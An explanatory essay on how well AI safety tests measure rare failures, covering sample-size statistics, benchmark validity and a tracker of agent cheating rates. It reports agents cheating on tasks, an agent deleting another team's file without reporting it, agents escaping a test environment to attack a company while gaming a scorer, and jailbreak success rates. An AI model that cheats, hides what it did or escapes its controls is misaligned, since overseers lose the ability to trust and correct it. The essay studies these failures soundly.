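A model with a failure rate of *p* has about a 5% chance of passing *n* independent tests when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, puts the limit at about 0.6%. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a model that receives a million such requests a day could fail up to once a day on average.

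The formula also gives the chance that a model with a known fault will pass:

| True failure rate | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Kaur assumes a practical ceiling of 100,000. A larger set would be hard to build, because the tester would have to write requests that truly differ from one another and score all the answers.

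The test prompts are probably not independent, because people usually write them in families, using a few templates and many paraphrases. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

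Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 answers in total, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. For one of the four, about half the sampled answers were worse than the refusal. Kaur points out that readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce bad answers, but not the share of the answers users receive that are bad.

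The test prompts may also differ from what people send the model in practice. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

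Kaur accepts the criticisms of safety tests but not some critics' conclusion that the tests are close to worthless, because the value of a test depends on how common the harm is. Existing tests give good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, and we want to know whether the model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. At 1%, we would expect about five failures, so the result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates in question are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and at 0.01% and 0.005% the odds barely change.

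Skilled attackers can test a model far more efficiently than a fixed list of prompts can. In one of Kaur's examples, a team's attack would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, as much as after about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, for a harm with a rate of one in a thousand. But if the team would break the acceptably safe model 85% of the time, a failed attack lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Readers can't tell these two teams apart from the success rate that testers usually report.

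To estimate the 90% figure, the team has to try its attack on a model known to have the fault. The team can introduce the fault deliberately, though the attack should work about as well on it as on a natural one. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a procedure cut failures from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 3,700 independent prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%. Many useful procedures could therefore look useless in a test of ordinary size. These figures also assume that a second training run would give the same result.

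### Safety benchmarks as surrogates

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Like a laboratory value in a drug trial, a benchmark score matters only if it predicts something people care about. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only predefined, known risks and 79% used a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

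A safety procedure can raise a model's pass rate while increasing the expected harm. If it prevents fifty rude replies but causes the model to give working instructions for a weapon once, the model passes 49 more tests but is more dangerous.

Even for a single kind of harm, the score leaves out how often users ask. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. In their data, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it was about seven times as likely to answer a request for sexual content. Those requests were also more than a hundred times as common, so by this formula the model would produce sexual content about 800 times as often as it would answer a request about self-harm. The formula doesn't account for how severe each harm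 is, and a rare answer about self-harm could lead to a death.

The answer key can be debatable too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes some borderline questions from its own test. In one, a model's operator has told it to keep its instructions secret, and the key counts obeying as "misaligned". In another, the model can share with safety researchers all its ideas for building more effective misaligned models or withhold some as too dangerous, and the key counts withholding as misaligned. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the "misaligned" answer to these questions, but did so on fewer than 1% of questions overall. When failures are that rare, a few disputed questions can account for much of the measured failure rate.

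Agents can also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. NIST, the American standards agency, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent finds information about the answer that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates.

Statisticians validate surrogate endpoints by comparing many trials. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same method to AI products. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, starts with past product changes whose effects were measured both on an offline evaluation score and on users in a randomised live test. After removing the measurement noise that hides part of the relationship, a company can estimate how well the effect on the score predicts the effect on users. It can then decide whether to release a new change, drop it or run a live test.

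For a public demonstration, Schultzberg used 183 headline tests from Upworthy, a website that had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge scored each headline from 0 to 100 for how clearly it told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After the correction for noise, changes in the judge's score explained only 2.3% of the variation in clicks. The method required a 134-point improvement in the score to release a new headline without a live test. The scale has only 100 points, so the method sent every change to a live test.

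These were not safety tests, and Schultzberg acknowledges a mismatch between what the judge scored and what the readers did, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. The study shows how to validate an evaluation and that a precise score can still predict very little, but it does not show that AI safety scores are equally poor predictors.

Two of Schultzberg's warnings apply directly to safety work, where AI models often judge other models' answers. The first is that a judge can be less accurate on a changed system's answers, which can hide an improvement. In one example, a change improves quality by two percentage points, but the judge is three points less likely to recognise a good answer from the changed system, so the score falls by a quarter of a point. Testing more answers would make the score more precise but would not correct the error. The second warning is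 that once a company releases changes based on the score alone, it stops collecting the evidence that would show whether the score is still reliable. Schultzberg recommends still sending a random share of those changes to live tests.

A comparable study of safety would need data on dozens of past changes in safety training, including each change's effect on a benchmark and on harm in use. A large developer could collect such data for common faults, such as cheating by coding agents, but not for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to record.

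### Gray Swan's tracker

The closest thing to outcome evidence across many models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat, rather than asking them questions about cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

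Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Across 20 models the cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
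| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to Faisal, the company pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

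The tracker can't show which safety procedures work. OpenAI's and Google's models differ in their training data, size, reinforcement learning and safety training, and nobody assigned procedures to developers at random. A low cheating rate might come from a particular safety step or from better-designed practice tasks. Two models from one developer are a closer comparison, but Anthropic could have changed many things between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the fall from 14.1% to 4.1% doesn't show which change was responsible. To measure the effect of one procedure, Anthropic would have to train a version of Opus 5.5 without it and have Gray Swan test both versions.

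The cheating rates also don't rank the models for safety in general. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less than Google's newest models, but Google's were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Cheating on small tasks is a surrogate for severe harms. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states the assumption behind this in its title. Faisal cites some support for it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Both cases make the link more plausible, but neither shows that halving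 the cheating rate would halve the chance of a disaster.

Evidence from actual use is plentiful but crude. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI model sorted them and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the reports can't show how often agents misbehave. Reports of drug reactions to the FDA have the same limits, though they can still draw attention to a problem. Counting cases in complete records would be better, but can still miss some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in full records of its agent tests, and warns that its counts are lower bounds.

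### The procedures with the best evidence

Showing a model the wanted behaviour directly has the best evidence behind it. In the shipping experiment, models learned all five demonstrated rules with or without midtraining. This evidence applies to harms that a developer can describe, show examples of and count, such as answering known kinds of dangerous request or cheating on familiar tasks. It is weaker for anything the examples leave out.

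Developers already use such training, along with other safeguards, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan found that a single attempt broke GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%. These rates are for whole models, so they can't be used to work out how much each safeguard contributes. Attackers can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would give a 51% chance of breaking Astra's safeguards. In practice, success depends on skill. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, so most people might never succeed, while an expert might need only a few tries.

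Researchers have reported that more varied safety training and inoculation prompting can help stop a model's cheating from spreading into worse behaviour. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to cheat where cheating is forbidden. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* objects that these results come from closed models and that the reports omit details others would need to repeat the work. Both methods are promising, but they need trials on models that outsiders can examine.

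Midtraining seems worth adding to good demonstrations, but it can't make up for bad ones. Rejecting cheats helps less than one would expect if other agents have already seen them. Consistency training needs a check that the model isn't already flawed.

No procedure has comparable evidence for the rarest and most severe harms, such as a model hiding its aims and escaping its developer's control. Ordinary tests are too small to measure a one-in-a-million failure, and the experiments that come closest use flaws that researchers created themselves.
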